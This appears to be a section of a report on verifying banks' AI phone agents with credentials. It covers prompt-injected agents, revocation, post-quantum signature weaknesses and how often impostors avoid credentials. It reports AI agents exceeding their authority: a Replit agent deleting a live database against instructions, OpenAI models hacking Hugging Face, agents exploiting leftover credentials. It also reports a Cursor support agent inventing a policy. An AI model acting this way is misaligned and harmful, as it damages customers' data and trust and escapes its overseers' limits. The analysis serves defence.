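SpruceID compares prompt injection to attempts to fool face-recognition systems, whose designers expect such attempts and use several layers of protection. It argues that a misled agent should still not be able to do much. An agent whose credential covers one customer and one payment can do less damage than one with access to every account. These limits do not restrict what the agent says, so the bank could also have separate software screen its words before the customer hears them, though this would add some delay.

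The credential makes a misled agent more dangerous than an ordinary impostor because the agent's false request passes the customer's usual checks. The phone shows the bank's name as verified, and if the customer calls back, the bank finds a genuine record of the call.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also go beyond its permissions without an outsider's help. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. It had been told not to change anything, but it still had the technical access to delete the data.

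A year later, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. The case is evidence that limits on an agent's authority may fail in practice, although it did not involve a bank or a customer credential. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a vulnerability or find a leftover credential that gives it more access.

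A list of permitted actions restrains an agent only if other software, such as the bank's authorisation server and payment system, enforces it. The bank also needs a way to suspend the agent at once, since an agent can make many unauthorised requests before a person reads the log.

Setting the limits is difficult because nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, a problem that Booth and colleagues also raise. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent keeps asking staff for more, which can lead to consent fatigue. If they are too broad, the credential authorises harmful actions. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions in advance, as one way to reduce these requests.

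A bank's AI agent with a valid credential can lead a customer to believe that the bank approved something it did not. If the customer's phone displays only the bank's name, the customer cannot see the limit that the agent has broken.

### Genuine agents that are wrong

An agent can give a false answer even when nobody has misled it and it has stayed within its permissions. In April 2025 an AI support agent for Cursor, a coding tool, told users that a subscription worked on only one device. The company had no such policy and apologised. Air Canada's chatbot made a similar error about refunds. In both cases customers were dealing with the company's real agent, so an identity check would have correctly verified the agent without correcting its answer.

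Banks do not appear to publish how often their agents give wrong answers. Even a modest error rate could affect many people, because every copy of an agent may repeat the same mistake. If a bank's agent makes 10,000 calls a day and an outdated rule affects 3% of them, 300 customers a day get the wrong answer until somebody corrects the rule. Human employees also follow mistaken instructions, but some of them may question a rule that makes no sense.

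Authentication could make customers less likely to question the agent. In the earlier experiment, a "Verified Number" label helped people decide to trust a call but not to recognise a scam. It is reasonable to infer that people would treat false advice in the same way, since a credential is meant to give them grounds for trust.

One advantage of credentials here is that the bank can find the 300 customers and correct the advice if it records each call and the permission behind it. To find them reliably, it must also record what the agent said, which creates sensitive data that thieves may want.

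### Slow revocation

The response to eMudhra's weak keys was fast by the standards of the web, but uneven. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October, while other software needed updates.

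If a thief could make 10,000 calls a day with a false agent, a delay of two hours and 53 minutes would allow about 1,200 calls, and a delay of three days would allow 30,000. A stolen agent key whose credential lasted ten minutes would allow at most about 70 calls. Short credential lifetimes would not limit a thief who had the bank's or issuer's signing key, because the thief could keep issuing new credentials. Phones would have to block the signing key itself.

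Chrome's response is a useful model for a register of agents. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that the browser blocked every certificate sharing the affected keys, without an update or restart. The researcher had proved the problem by signing a harmless message with each key, so browser makers did not have to rely on an unsupported accusation. A register could act on the same kind of proof before a longer investigation.

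Quick revocation can harm honest organisations too. Mozilla also removed the parent certificate from the list that other software uses, and Jackson warned that users of that software would lose access to some servers until the servers switched certificates. If a register withdrew a bank's credential by mistake, the bank's real fraud warnings would look like scams. The bank would need a spare credential under a different key, and customers would still need the phone number on their card.

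Revoking an agent's credential also doesn't remove the cause of its behaviour. If a false document misled one copy, a replacement with a new credential may read the same document. The bank has to stop the task and remove the document before it starts another copy.

### Weaknesses in the signatures themselves

All of these checks assume that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies have not published their methods.

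The US National Security Agency used stronger words, saying in an advisory that the discoveries and existing concerns about quantum computing together present "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The two statements are compatible, because a serious threat need not be immediate. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat but researchers expect attacks to improve.

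Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting certification authorities' P-256 keys, a common type, from 15 March 2027 (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). According to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), about a quarter of unexpired web certificates depend on such a key, but nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, so most websites can switch at an ordinary renewal. Garrett infers from Chrome's plan that P-256 may now be weaker than an older alternative, but stresses that this is a guess.

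The change may be harder for the phone network. STIR/SHAKEN specifies P-256 for signing calls, and Chrome's deadline does not apply to phone companies. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes, while a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, is 2,420 bytes. An agent's credential could carry the larger signature over the internet, but the messages that set up phone calls have less room. Older hardware is another obstacle. Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only two older types of key.

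Identity checks on the web also lag behind encryption in post-quantum protection. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network use post-quantum protection to establish encryption keys, but still rely on older certificates to prove a website's identity. Upgrading encryption first made sense because an adversary can record data now and decrypt it later, whereas a signature forged later cannot deceive a customer during a call that has already ended. It could still cast doubt on old records, such as a signed answer that a bank keeps in case of a dispute.

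If forging signatures became practical, revoking one key would not help, because a new key of the same type would be just as weak. The system would need a different signature method. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for a full post-quantum upgrade from 2029 to 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027.

New signature methods can also fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected, but a register that starts now should let issuers replace the signature method without replacing every customer's phone. During a change of method, phones could require two signatures made by different methods, so that a forger would have to break both.

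### Whether impostors would avoid the credential

Impostors can avoid all of these checks if they can call without a credential. In Singapore, for example, people posing as officials mostly used phone calls and WhatsApp instead of the protected gov.sg name.

As with verified names on calls, how much a missing credential reveals depends on the share *c* of genuine contacts that carry one. Suppose first that no impostor has a credential. All impostor contacts then lack one, compared with a share 1 − *c* of genuine contacts. By Bayes' rule, a missing credential multiplies the odds of fraud by

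1 / (1 − *c*)

At 20% coverage, close to the share of traffic that smaller US phone companies sign, a missing credential raises the odds that the sender is an impostor by a factor of only 1.25. The factor is 6.7 at 85%, roughly the rate for the seven largest US carriers, and 100 at 99%. A missing credential is therefore strong evidence of an impostor only when coverage is high.

Some impostors will probably obtain credentials through false enrolment or theft. If *h* is the share of impostors who do, a missing credential multiplies the odds of fraud by (1 − *h*) / (1 − *c*), and a valid one by *h* / *c*. The table compares two values of *h*, the higher of which, 48%, is the reported share of illegal US calls with an A-level attestation.

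| Genuine contacts with a credential | Missing, *h* = 5% | Valid, *h* = 5% | Missing, *h* = 48% | Valid, *h* = 48% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 6.3 | 0.06 | 3.5 | 0.56 |
| 99% | 95 | 0.05 | 52 | 0.48 |

If 20% of genuine callers and 48% of impostors hold credentials, a valid credential raises the probability that a caller is an impostor. If 99% of genuine callers hold credentials, a missing one is a strong warning whether 5% or 48% of impostors have them. Impostors with credentials are then the worse problem. If 5% of impostors have credentials and customers are 20 times as likely to obey them as other impostors, they account for slightly more than half of all successful frauds (5 × 20 / (5 × 20 + 95) ≈ 51%).

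The credential system for a bank's AI agents should also cover its staff and outside call centres. Otherwise, an impostor can claim to be a human employee. If AI agents make half of the bank's calls and only they carry credentials, *c* cannot exceed 50%, and a missing credential at most doubles the odds of fraud.

A single bank could reach high coverage long before the whole country does by promising that every call it makes will carry a credential. Impostors might then pose as a toll agency or another organisation that has made no such promise, or move to a messaging app where customers do not expect a credential. The bank can extend its promise to those apps, but it cannot make the promise for other organisations.

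Customers often don't notice when a verification mark is missing, so the phone would have to respond automatically. Blocking every call that claims to be from the bank but lacks a credential would stop the most fraud, if the phone could detect the claim. But if a bank makes 10,000 genuine calls a day and 99% of them carry a credential, the other 100 would be blocked, and some of those could be warnings about a real theft.
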